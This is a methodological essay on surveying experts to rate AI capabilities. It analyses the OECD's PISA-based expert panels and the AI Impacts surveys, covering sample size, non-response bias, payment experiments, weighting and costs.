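Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that many researchers worry that interaction makes judgements correlate, but that discussion also gives experts a better common understanding of the question. They favour the IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues followed. Experts first answer alone, then see and discuss one another's answers, and finally give a second, anonymous estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates and does not ask for consensus. Separate and anonymous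 answers reduce the pressure to conform, but an argument that convinced every expert during the discussion will still influence all of their second estimates.

### When the additional experts know less

An organiser who starts with the best-informed specialists has to look further from the topic to fill a larger sample. If the newcomers know less about current AI, the average may become more biased as it becomes more precise. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

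total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a panel of 12 specialists rates AI 3 points too low on average and has a standard error of 4.6. Its total error is 5.5 points. A sample of 33 experts has a standard error of 2.8, but if its members rate AI 6 points too low on average, the total error is 6.6. Recruiting more people like them would not bring the total error below 6 points, which is still more than the specialists' 5.5.

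The larger sample does better if its bias stays below about 4.7 points. With the same 3-point bias as the specialists, its total error would be 4.1 points. The result depends on whether the newcomers are less accurate, which an organiser should not infer from job titles. The OECD's 33 new experts included 15 graduate students, some of whom may have followed the latest systems more closely than senior professors did.

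Less expert members can improve an average if their mistakes differ from those of the other members, a point Mannes and colleagues draw from Hogarth's 1978 model. Ten close colleagues whose errors have an SD of 15 points and a c of 0.5 would produce an average with a typical error of 11.1 points. With ten people from different fields, an SD of 20 points and a c of 0.1, the typical error would be 8.7 points. A slightly worse rater of AI from another field may therefore be worth adding, while another colleague from the same laboratory may add very little.

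### Selecting and weighting the best experts

*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) used simulations and 90 existing data sets to study averaging the judgments of only the people with the best past records. It found that the average of five knowledgeable judges was accurate under a wide range of conditions. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, recommends this approach for pools of 30 to 100 people whose past performance the organiser can rank.

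The method does not depend on finding the single best expert. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people can often recognise the better members of a group but not the best one. They also warn that people mistake confidence, talkativeness and having more information for expertise. Organisers of AI ratings risk making these mistakes because they rarely have a record of experts' past accuracy.

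Performance weighting creates a record of each expert's accuracy by testing the experts on questions from their own field. Its best-known form is Roger Cooke's classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite a validation exercise covering 33 professional studies, in which 320 experts made 3,777 assessments on such questions. Researchers can calculate the weights from some of these answers and test the weighted average on the rest.

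Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits. Organisers cannot easily construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise, they argued, and a poor measure would give extra influence to the wrong people. A published reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public performance data. Hanea and colleagues take a middle position. They think past performance could be a useful guide, but see good reasons to avoid weights based on anything else, including self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts.

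For ratings of AI, an organiser could create questions to check the experts' accuracy by running a current system on part of the test and keeping the results secret until the experts have answered. But a short set would not reliably separate good raters from slightly better ones. If one expert is right on 70% of such questions and another on 80%, the weaker expert will score at least as well as the stronger one in about 40% of ten-question sets. Experts who already have more than 100 questions to rate may be unwilling to answer a longer set. Without a good measure of accuracy, weighting the experts equally is safer.

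### Dominance, groupthink and narrow selection in small panels

Small panels have their own shared errors. A charismatic or senior member can win others over without better evidence. In groupthink, members avoid raising doubts because they value agreement, so the discussion covers only ideas everyone finds acceptable. The OECD gave these risks as one reason for trying a survey without discussion. Murray and colleagues kept their groups small because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of every member's opinion.

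Social pressure probably had little effect on the OECD's published figures for 2021, which come from ratings the experts made before the meeting. The choice of experts is a more plausible source of shared error.

Other computer scientists, and social scientists who worked on the economic effects of AI, recommended the experts for the 2016 pilot. Six of those experts returned in 2021, and the first group recommended most of the five newcomers. Seven of the 11 listed language processing or computational linguistics among their fields. Only two listed vision, although many numeracy questions depend on images. Research in favour of small groups often assumes a different kind of selection. The Santa Fe Institute, for example, reports that groups of about five to seven randomly picked members are likely to outperform larger ones on some decisions.

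A large sample recruited through the same network as a small panel would probably have the same gaps in knowledge. An organiser who wants more independent opinions has to look for experts outside that network.

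## Finding and approaching qualified experts

For its larger survey, the OECD needed people outside its standing group who knew enough about current AI to rate it. It approached 170 experienced computer scientists, and 18 finished the survey. The others dropped out at different stages, and knowing where and why can help an organiser plan a better search.

### Deciding who qualifies

The definition of an expert determines how many people an organiser can ask and what their ratings mean. Baret and colleagues wanted computer scientists from a mix of genders and countries, whose fields together covered everything the test required of AI, such as language processing, computer vision and reasoning. They rejected crowdsourcing, an open call to anyone online, because it would not ensure enough expertise. They could not divide the questions between vision and language specialists, because many questions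 required both skills.

Under this definition, the organiser has to judge each person separately. AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses a rule that anyone can check. Its recent surveys define an expert as anyone who published in a given year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

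Another team could apply the same rule next year and get a comparable list. However, a mathematician who studies training algorithms can qualify by publishing at these venues without following what current systems can do. The rule also excludes an engineer who tests language models every day at a company that publishes nothing.

Invitations can reach the wrong people even when the rule for choosing experts is clear, so an organiser who works from a long list of e-mail addresses should check who is answering. The organisers of the AI Impacts survey that ran in December 2024 received 2,052 replies but analysed only 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. They removed the other 23% because those people had been invited by mistake.

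### Lists from referrals and lists from publications

The OECD built its list mainly by snowballing, which means asking known experts to name others. Its core experts, a standing group of 10 to 15 members, recommended 119 of the 170 people, an average of roughly 8 to 12 names each. The project team found the other 51 on the web pages of research laboratories, in lists of conference attendees, and through public and private organisations. The final list had 111 men and 59 women from 19 countries.

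Referrals are a quick way to find people whose knowledge a colleague can vouch for, but they limit the search to the core experts' network. The OECD reached the graduate students through its core experts and a form it sent to university forums.

The OECD offered co-authorship to people who completed the survey, so the author list of its chapter on the school tests gives a rough idea of who took part. Of the chapter's 37 authors from outside the organisation, 12 worked at one university, the Universitat Politècnica de València, even though the list of people approached covered 19 countries. The 37 seem to include some core experts as well as new ones, so the share among the new experts may differ.

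A list built from publications depends much less on whom the organiser knows. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names in 2023 from papers published the year before at the six venues. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%) in the papers and other sources. Of those addresses, 1,607 did not work, which left 18,459 people they could reach, more than 100 times as many as the OECD approached.

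The exact choice of venues may not matter much. AI Impacts used only NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 and added the other four in 2023. To check whether the addition changed the results, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 participants who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not. The two groups' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task differed by about three months.

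These surveys mainly ask for forecasts, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. Their recruitment methods can be used to collect ratings of current AI, but their results cannot replace those ratings. Their timetable would also be too slow for ratings. AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026, 21 months later. A forecast for 2040 may still be useful after that delay, but a rating of current AI would describe systems that newer ones had already replaced.

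An organiser who needs a few dozen experts can start with a random draw from recent authors in the relevant subfields, which gives people outside the organiser's network a chance to be picked. Referrals can then fill gaps, for example if the draw produces too few people who know about both images and language.

### The first e-mail

The OECD used the foot-in-the-door technique, in which an organiser makes a small request before a larger one. Baret and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser as evidence that people agree to a request more readily after committing to a similar action. The first e-mail briefly presented the project, invited the expert to take a survey and join the project's community, and asked whether they wanted to learn more. It gave few details of the survey. If a core expert had recommended the person, the e-mail named that colleague and offered an online call.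 Only people who expressed interest received a second e-mail, which described the survey and what they would get for completing it.

The OECD sent everyone the small request first, so its trial cannot show whether this technique led more experts to finish the survey. Testing that would have required sending some experts the full details at the start and comparing the two groups' completion rates. Comparing first replies would not be enough, because more people will agree to hear about a survey than to spend hours on it.

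With the two-step approach, the team also learned who was interested before explaining the survey in detail, and most people who later withdrew told the team why. They usually cited a lack of time or of interest in the survey, but 15 of those who withdrew still wanted to meet the team and hear about the project. An organiser could invite such people to a discussion or ask them to check the questions.

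AI Impacts used a more conventional approach, recruiting by e-mail. In 2023, it announced the survey, sent each person a private link a few days later, and followed up with at least four reminders. Reminders seem to be important. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods by their leader, Katja Grace, different versions of the 2022 invitation had response rates of 8 to 9% before repeated reminders raised the rate to about 17%. She also varied the logos and affiliations in the invitation and saw no systematic effect, although this was not a careful experiment.

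Both organisations kept their first message vague. The OECD did this to ask for only a small commitment at first. AI Impacts did not want people's opinions to affect whether they took part, so it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention that some questions concerned human extinction.

AI Impacts also paid participants. Before the main survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues offered one pilot group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and a second group nothing. Each group contained about 1,000 people. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They estimated that a typical participant needed 16 minutes, so $50 works out to almost $190 an hour.

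### From 170 names to 18 completed surveys

| | Referred by core experts | Found by the project team | All experienced experts | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 119 | 51 | 170 | Unknown |
| Replied with interest | 34 | 10 | 44 | 19 |
| Reply rate | 28.6% | 19.6% | 25.9% | Unknown |
| Finished the survey | 13 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Completion rate (share of those who replied) | 38% | 50% | 41% | 79% |
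| Finished, as a share of those approached | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.6% | Unknown |

Of the 170 experienced experts, 126 did not reply with interest, and none of them had seen the details of the survey by then. Another 26 replied with interest but did not finish the survey.

Core experts had recommended 70% of the people the OECD approached and 77% of the 44 who replied. If referrals had made no difference, about 31 of the replies would have come from referred experts, and 34 did. The OECD tested the difference between the two groups and found it was not statistically significant. Baret and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the 77% figure that referrals are important.

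With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The reply rate was 9 percentage points higher for referred experts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points lower to 22 points higher. An organiser would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. Even then, the comparison would not isolate the effect of a referral, because referred experts were also offered a call and core experts may have recommended people they expected to say yes.

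By the end of the survey, the difference had almost disappeared. Of the experts approached, 10.9% of those who had been referred finished the survey, compared with 9.8% of the others. The clearest benefit of referrals was supplying most of the names.

Including the graduate students makes recruitment look more successful than it was. Baret and colleagues report that 33 of 63 interested people finished (52%), but the rate was 41% among experienced experts and 79% among students. The total of "189+" people contacted is also misleading, because it adds the 170 experienced experts contacted to the 19 students who had already responded to the form. Nobody knows how many students saw the form and ignored it. If it reached 200 students, the 15 who finished would be 7.5% of them, compared with about 11% of the experienced experts contacted.

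Students made up 15 of the 33 finishers. At the OECD's rate of 10.6%, an organiser who wants 33 experienced computer scientists would have to approach about 310 people. Recruiting 36 raters, the number needed for a reliability of 0.9 when single-rater reliability is 0.2, would take about 340 approaches. Because the rate is based on only 18 finishers, the number of approaches needed to recruit 36 raters could be anywhere from about 220 to 530. The rate also averages across experts who received different offers, including some who were offered nothing, and might be higher if everyone received the best offer.

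The OECD had a completion rate of 10.6%, compared with 14.4% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which 2,650 people finished. The AI Impacts survey was much less demanding, since each person answered only a selection of the questions. Completion rates are a closer comparison than initial response rates, because the OECD's reply rate of 25.9% includes people who only expressed interest. The AI Impacts response rate counts the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses.

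In that survey, 95% of people who answered at least one question finished, whereas at the OECD, 59% of the experienced experts who had expressed interest did not finish. An organiser with a long questionnaire should therefore expect many experts to drop out, even if many express interest at first.

Response rates may also be falling. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the December 2024 survey and received replies from 10%. The 2023 rate was higher, at 15% of working addresses or 13.8% of all addresses.

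### How non-response bias works

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who take part in a survey would answer differently from people who do not. If half of 1,000 invited researchers would rate AI at 70% on a test and the other half at 40%, the average for the whole group is 55%. But if 15% of the first half and 5% of the second take part, the organiser receives 75 high ratings and 25 low ones, which average 62.5%. Inviting 10,000 similar researchers would bring in ten times as many ratings, but the average would still be 7.5 points too high.

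The size of the error follows from a short formula:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of participants − average of non-participants)

In this example, the 900 people who did not take part would have given an average rating of 54.2%. The bias is therefore 0.9 × 8.3, or 7.5 points.

The average is biased when optimists and sceptics take part at different rates, whether the overall response rate is low or high. If 10% of each group had taken part, the expected average would have been correct. If 80% of the optimists and 40% of the sceptics had taken part, the response rate would have been 60%, but the average would still have been 5 points too high.

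A low response rate leaves more room for error. If 15% of a list takes part and rates AI at 60% on average, the average for the whole list could lie anywhere between 9% and 94%. To narrow that range, the organiser needs information about the people who did not answer.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public sources to find their gender, region, career stage, number of citations and type of employer. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the people contacted in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

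Unequal participation distorts the result only if the missing groups hold different views. Grace and colleagues found that most of these characteristics were not significantly linked to people's forecasts. One exception was that participants with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

Even if a group that responds less often has clearly different opinions, its low participation may have only a small effect on the average. If industry researchers were 25% of the non-respondents in a survey like this one, they would be about 15% of the respondents. If they also rated AI 20 points higher than everyone else, their low participation would make the overall average less than 2 points too low. An organiser who knows each person's employer can also correct for this by giving more weight to the industry researchers who did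 answer.

Differences in interest are harder to check, because no public record shows how much someone cares about a topic. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people who worry about AI are more willing to take part, which would inflate the risk estimates. AI Impacts replies that only 10.3% of participants in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very advanced AI. Participants who had thought little about those effects gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample.

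That is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the median of 5%. The evidence is weaker for a survey that reports averages, because a small group with extreme answers can shift an average without affecting the median. Participants who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, so interest appears to be linked to people's answers. An organiser who averages ratings of AI should therefore ask participants how closely they follow the field, and check whether the average changes without the keenest participants.

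Asking people why they declined is less informative. AI Impacts included a link for giving reasons in its 2024 survey, but only about a dozen people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace points out that even "no time" can be ambiguous, because someone who cared more about the topic might have found the time.

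Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 as a stronger test. If the additional participants this attracts answer like the others, the organiser has some reason to think the remaining non-participants would too. If they answer differently, the original average was probably biased.

Researchers cannot learn much from a survey as small as the OECD's by comparing the people who finished with those who did not. Women were 35% of the experienced experts on the list. If men and women had been equally likely to finish, the number of women among the 18 finishers could have ranged from about 3 to 10 by chance.

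### Why industry experts are missing

Baret and colleagues say that computer scientists in industry often feel uncomfortable taking part in such surveys because they are bound by business secrecy, and that larger payments may be needed to persuade them. The OECD's chapter on the school tests had 37 outside authors, only two of whom gave a company as their employer.

Even a numerical rating can reveal confidential information. An employee who expresses certainty that AI can solve a question no published system has solved may be disclosing an internal result. The risk increases when the organiser asks for written reasons, as the OECD did, or publishes the participants' names. Offering co-authorship may therefore deter the experts who know most about unreleased systems.

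The OECD's experts should not have needed secret knowledge, because their instructions limited them to techniques already covered in the research literature. Still, an engineer who has watched an unreleased system solve similar questions will find it difficult to ignore that when rating AI. Academics do not have this problem, but they may learn about an advance only when a company announces it. If so, a sample of mostly academics would tend to rate AI too low during periods of rapid progress.

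Lists built from publications miss many of the same people. Portfolio reports that the December 2024 survey team thought their survey probably under-represented researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Reminders and payments cannot recruit people who are not on the list. Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal their absence, because both groups come from the same list.

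An organiser could search for these people separately and make it safer for them to answer. The survey could ask only about named, publicly available systems, make written reasons optional and keep participants anonymous. Anonymity alone is unlikely to be enough. AI Impacts promised to anonymise its results in 2023, but industry researchers were still much less likely than academics to take part.

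## What payment and co-authorship do to participation

The OECD's first e-mail did not mention a reward. The second went only to the 44 experienced computer scientists who had expressed interest. The OECD had divided them at random into four groups of 11, and it offered one group an honorarium of EUR 800, one co-authorship of a future report, one both, and one neither. Outside this experiment, the OECD offered every graduate student EUR 250.

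Because the offers were assigned at random, the groups should differ in field, seniority and country only by chance. If one group finished the survey much more often than another, the offer is the likely reason.

### Results of the four offers

Baret and colleagues report that more than half of the experts offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Offering both had the strongest effect, and few of those offered neither finished. In a group of 11, more than half means at least six people, and fewer than one in five means at most two. The last column of the table follows from these descriptions and the total of 18 finishers.

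| Offer | Completion as the OECD describes it | Finishers out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 800 and co-authorship | Highest of the four groups | 7 or more |
| EUR 800 | More than half | 6 or more |
| Co-authorship | Less than one in five | 2 or fewer |
| Neither | Low | 5 or fewer |

After the survey, the OECD gave both rewards, for ethical reasons, to everyone in the experiment who had finished, including those it had promised nothing. This does not weaken the test, because the experts had decided whether to finish based on what they expected to receive. Repeating the test with the same people would be hard, though, because experts who once received EUR 800 without having been promised it would probably expect payment the next time, whatever the invitation said.

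### What groups of 11 can show

Baret and colleagues conclude that money clearly matters most, but comparing single groups supports this only weakly. If six of 11 experts finished when offered money and two of 11 when offered co-authorship, the difference would be 36 percentage points. If both offers worked equally well, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts every possible way of dividing the finishers between them.

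Combining the four groups also makes better use of the data. Of the 44 experts, 22 were promised EUR 800 and 22 were not, and 11 people in each half were offered co-authorship. An organiser can therefore compare everyone who was promised payment with everyone who was not, because co-authorship affects both halves equally.

At least 13 of the 22 experts offered payment finished, compared with at most five of the 22 who were not offered it. The smallest gap that fits the OECD's description is 13 to five, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03. A split of 14 to four would give 0.005. The evidence that payment increased completion is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 13 and five finishers, the completion rates are 59% and 23%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 58 percentage points.

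The same method gives a less clear answer for co-authorship. Of the 22 experts offered it, between seven and 12 finished, which leaves between six and 11 of the other 22. Even the most favourable split, 12 to six, would occur by chance about 12% of the time if co-authorship had no effect, so the trial cannot show whether adding co-authorship to a payment is worthwhile. An organiser would need about 160 experts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 55% to 70%. At the OECD's reply rate, finding 320 interested experts would mean approaching more than 1,200.

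The trial also did not test whether payment helps recruitment, because the 126 experienced experts who did not reply with interest never learned that some of their colleagues would be paid. Offering EUR 800 in the first e-mail might have persuaded some of them to reply, but it might also have attracted people who liked the fee and gave up when they saw the questions. AI Impacts' $50 payment raised participation among people who had not yet agreed to take part, but for a much shorter survey.

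Of the 19 graduate students, 15 finished for EUR 250, less than a third of the EUR 800 offered to professors. But the OECD had no unpaid group of students for comparison, and all 19 had already responded to a form. The students may also have had more free time than the professors, or the smaller payment may have been worth more to them. The result suggests that students are cheaper to recruit, but it doesn't show how much the payment increased their participation.

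### Why finishers named interest rather than money

At the end of the survey, the OECD asked experts why they had answered and gave them four options. Interest in the assessment and its questions was the strongest reported motive, and co-authorship was the weakest. An organiser who relied only on these answers might decide not to pay experts.

The two findings are compatible, because payment can increase participation even among experts whose main motive is interest. Suppose 11 experts all find the questions interesting. Two would finish the survey without payment, four more would finish only for EUR 800, and five are too busy in either case. Paying them triples the number of completed surveys from two to six, and all six experts who finish can truthfully name interest as their main motive.

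All 44 experts in the OECD's experiment had to express interest to be included, and they did so before they heard about any reward, so initial interest could not explain much of the difference between the groups. Those who later withdrew typically cited a lack of time or of interest in the survey, and a payment can make it easier to justify spending working hours on it.

Only people who finished reached the question about motives, so the answers exclude any expert who dropped out because they were not offered payment. Some finishers may also have named scientific curiosity rather than money because it is the more respectable motive for a researcher.

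Co-authorship ranked low partly because no more than 12 of the 18 experienced finishers had been offered it, and the others could hardly name it as their reason for answering. A fairer comparison would use only the group offered both payment and co-authorship, but that group had at most 11 finishers.

Research on surveys uses both people's stated reasons for taking part and experiments that vary the payment. *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013) begins its review of research since 2002 with people's explanations of why they would take part in a hypothetical survey. Such answers can help an organiser write an invitation, for example by showing that experts want to see the questions early. But the organiser has to vary the payment to find out whether it is necessary.

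### Prepaid, promised and donated money

Most research on survey incentives concerns members of the public who receive a few dollars. It supports the OECD's view that money works but, unlike the OECD, favours paying in advance. *The Effect of Incentives on Response Rates in Interviewer Mediated Surveys* describes Church's 1993 analysis of 38 postal survey studies, which included 74 comparisons between people with and without an incentive. Rewards sent with the questionnaire raised response rates more than rewards promised for returning it. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive*, a report on a web survey experiment, cites Singer and Ye, among others, for the findings that prepayment works better than promised payment and that money works better than other gifts.

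A 2008 review of telephone surveys by Cantor, O'Hare and O'Connor found that prepaid amounts as small as $1 to $5 raised response rates, while promises of $5 to $25 tended not to. A small prepayment is too little to compensate people for their time, so it probably works because they feel they should return a favour, or because it shows that the sender is serious.

The OECD promised its EUR 800 rather than prepaying it, and the payment still appears to have worked. The amount was far larger than those in the telephone surveys and may have served as ordinary pay for a piece of work. Prepaying it would also have been expensive. If six of every 11 interested experts finish, an organiser needs about 183 of them to get 100 completions. Paying all of them in advance would cost about EUR 147,000, compared with EUR 80,000 for paying only those who finish. The extra EUR 67,000 would go to people who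 did not finish, unless prepayment persuaded more of them to continue.

The advantage of paying first is less certain for online surveys. Gallup, a polling company, concludes from its web survey experiment that paying afterwards may be better, because it is easier to administer and its total effect may justify it. Gallup also calls for more research on the type and amount of payment.

An organiser could combine the two methods by sending a small sum with the first message and promising the honorarium for a completed survey. In the experiment with gift cards, an initial $2 in cash followed by a second cash incentive of $5 produced the lowest cost per completed survey and the largest share of respondents aged 18 to 49. Incentives can therefore change who takes part as well as how many. For a survey of AI experts, a fixed sum may attract doctoral students and early-career researchers more than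 well-paid engineers in industry.

Payment seems to matter most when a survey is demanding. In *Predicting Response Rates Once Again*, Heimgartner and Axhausen compare response rates with a points score for how much work each survey requires. Response rates fall as the work increases. Effort spent on recruiting participants raises the rates for short and long surveys alike, while incentives make them fall less steeply. Above 2,000 points, only surveys that combined recruitment effort with incentives kept high response rates.

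The OECD's results fit this pattern. It recruited people through colleagues and an introductory e-mail, but most of those who were not offered payment did not finish. A ten-minute questionnaire may therefore not need EUR 800 per person. For shorter surveys, AI Impacts' $50 is a more relevant starting point.

Some surveys of AI researchers offer a donation to charity instead. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael and colleagues surveyed active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, about debates in the field. They did not ask for ratings of AI on test questions. Their invitation to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, mentioned the donation. They also advertised the survey on social media, including the Chinese platform WeChat.

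*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the NLP Community Metasurvey received 327 valid responses, and that another NLP survey, distributed in a similar way, received 180. The difference is poor evidence that donations increase participation, because the second survey was about matching papers with reviewers and its invitations went out at a different time. To measure the effect of the donation, the Metasurvey's organisers would have had to leave it out of a random selection of invitations.

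A donation may still be useful for experts whose employers restrict outside income. It also avoids some of the paperwork of paying individuals in many countries. An organiser could let each expert choose between a fee and a donation, as AI Impacts did.

### Payment for accuracy

An honorarium rewards an expert for finishing, however good or bad the ratings are. Economists who study beliefs often pay for accuracy instead, using a scoring rule that makes honesty the most profitable strategy. A simple rule for a yes-or-no question is:

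payment = EUR 800 × (1 − (stated probability − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if AI solves the question and 0 if it does not. Suppose an expert believes AI has a 70% chance of success. Answering 70% gives an expected payment of EUR 632, compared with EUR 560 for answering 100% and EUR 600 for answering 50%. The expert therefore has no financial reason to exaggerate or to be overly cautious.

The rule works only if somebody eventually observes the outcome. The OECD's experts rated a system that no team was going to build, so the organiser could not tell which of them was right.

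If experts were paid according to how closely their ratings matched an existing general chatbot's results, they would earn more by predicting how that chatbot will do than by giving their honest opinion of a system adapted to the test.

Agreement between experts cannot replace the missing outcome either. If the organiser paid each expert for being close to the group's average, an expert who knew of an unusual new result would lose money by using it in their ratings. Experts would try to guess the average opinion, and their errors would become more alike.

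Some expert surveys ask questions whose answers can be checked. Henning and colleagues (2023) asked experts to predict the risk preferences of farmers in European countries, which researchers can measure, and examined whether financial incentives could improve the predictions. A comparable task for AI would be to predict how a named, publicly available model will perform on unpublished questions. But the organiser could run the model on those questions, and would need the experts' predictions only to check how well they know current systems.

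Even when a question has a known answer, complicated payment rules may not improve the data. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two such rules with asking people online for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. Under the binarized scoring rule, a more accurate answer gives the person a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the other rule, the person's stated probability determines whether they bet on the event or on a lottery with known odds. Both rules should encourage honest answers in theory, but *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, reports that they did not always produce better data.

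For ratings of a hypothetical system, a fixed honorarium is therefore the more defensible choice. It gives experts no financial reason to rate AI high or low, but it doesn't reward care either, since someone who answers at random in ten minutes earns as much as someone who reads every question. The organiser can make payment conditional on visible work, such as a description of the imagined system and a short reason for each rating, as long as payment does not depend on whether the organiser likes the answers.

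### The cost of 100 experts

The honoraria offered for the OECD's survey came to about EUR 18,000, with EUR 14,400 for 18 experienced experts and EUR 3,750 for 15 students. At the same rate of EUR 800 each, 100 experienced experts would cost EUR 80,000.

The number of experts an organiser must approach depends on what share reply with interest and what share of those finish the survey. In the OECD's survey, 25.9% of the experienced experts replied with interest. If six of every 11 interested experts finish when paid, 14.1% of those approached will finish, so 100 completed surveys require about 710 approaches. The OECD's overall rate was lower, at 10.6%, because half of its interested experts were not offered payment.

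| Experienced experts who finish | Approaches | Honoraria | Standard error if the SD is 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85 | EUR 9,600 | 4.6 |
| 33 | 230 | EUR 26,400 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 710 | EUR 80,000 | 1.6 |

These estimates of how many approaches are needed are rough. The 95% confidence interval for a completion rate of six out of 11 runs from 28% to 79%, so 100 finishers could require from about 500 to 1,400 approaches. The honoraria are easier to predict because the organiser pays only people who finish.

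Staff time is an additional cost. If finding an expert, checking their field and writing to them takes half an hour, 710 approaches take 355 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. At an assumed EUR 60 an hour, that adds about EUR 21,000 and brings the total to roughly EUR 100,000, excluding time spent answering questions, arranging payments and analysing the results. Baret and colleagues found that collecting expert judgements took more money and time than they had expected, from both the project team and the experts.

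Part of the money goes to people who would have finished anyway. With 13 of 22 paid experts and five of 22 unpaid experts finishing, the honoraria would total EUR 10,400 and produce eight additional completed surveys. Each additional survey would therefore cost EUR 1,300, rather than the EUR 800 paid to each finisher. This cost would be lower if the true gap between the groups were wider.

An organiser could try to avoid paying honoraria by approaching more people. The OECD's unpaid groups had a completion rate of at most 23%. At that rate, the organiser would have to approach at least 1,700 people to get 100 to finish, about 1,000 more than with payment. Paying therefore costs roughly EUR 80 in honoraria for each approach avoided. If an approach costs EUR 30 in staff time, the unpaid survey is cheaper by this calculation.

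The organiser may run out of suitable people to invite, since few have both the right expertise and an interest in such work. Fewer than 6% of those approached would finish, which also increases the risk of bias if the volunteers have unusual opinions about AI. Hiring students at EUR 250 each would lower the cost of 100 participants to EUR 25,000, but the survey would then measure students' judgement instead of experts'.

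The table shows that each point of reduction in the standard error costs more as the sample grows. Going from 12 experts to 33 costs EUR 16,800 in honoraria and lowers the standard error by 1.8 points, which is about EUR 9,300 per point. Adding another 67 experts, for a total of 100, costs a further EUR 53,600 and lowers it by 1.2 points, or about EUR 45,000 per point. Both calculations assume that the experts' errors are independent. If the experts share some of their mistakes, each point of real improvement costs more.

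## What changed when the OECD asked 33 experts as well as 12

In a larger survey, the OECD asked 33 new experts to rate AI on 20 school science questions that 12 of its core experts had also rated. The new experts were less confident in AI than the core experts at every level of difficulty, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The OECD's 2023 report treated the two results as similar and concluded in a heading that "More experts do not add value to the results". The data do not support such a broad conclusion, because the groups were small and differed in much more than size.

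### The two sets of ratings

The 20 questions came from the 2006 and 2015 editions of PISA and covered topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. PISA science questions have six levels of difficulty. A question at Level 1 or 2 may require only a simple scientific fact. At Levels 3 and 4, students have to pick out the relevant information from competing claims or use what they know to make a prediction. At Levels 5 and 6, they may have to work out which hypothesis a study tests, or build a model that explains a phenomenon.

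The table shows each group's average confidence that the AI of 2022 could solve the questions.

| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 new experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% | 5 points |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% | 11 points |

Both groups put the levels in the same order, so the new experts seem to have understood the task without any contact with one another. On the hard questions, however, the core experts' average is above 50% and the new experts' average is below it. An education ministry that saw only one of these averages could therefore conclude either that AI could probably solve hard school science questions or that it probably could not, depending on which group the average came from.

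The OECD also published an overall figure of 61% for science but did not say which group of experts it came from. It could have come from either group, depending on how many of the 20 questions were easy.

### How certain the gap is

The OECD reports that ratings in the two groups varied to a similar degree. With an SD of about 16 points, which is typical of its literacy and science assessments, the standard errors are 4.6 points for the core experts and 2.8 for the new ones. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of:

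√(4.6² + 2.8²) = 5.4 points

The core experts' overall average was about 65% and the new experts' was 57%, a gap of 8 points, assuming that a third of the questions fell into each difficulty band. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3 to 19 points, with negative values meaning that the new experts were more confident. If both kinds of expert held the same views on average, a gap of at least 8 points would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

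The trial therefore shows neither that the groups differed nor that they agreed. With 12 people in one group and 33 in the other, the OECD had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 points or more. An organiser would need about 175 experts in each group to have the same chance of showing that the two agree to within 5 points, even if their true averages were identical.

The same people rated all three levels, so the new experts' lower ratings at each level are not three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 30 of the new experts gave an average rating of 62%, and the other three rated every question at 10%. Those three would lower the group's average to 57% overall and would also lower it at each level. The gaps at single levels are also less certain than the overall gap, because each expert's average for one level covers fewer questions.

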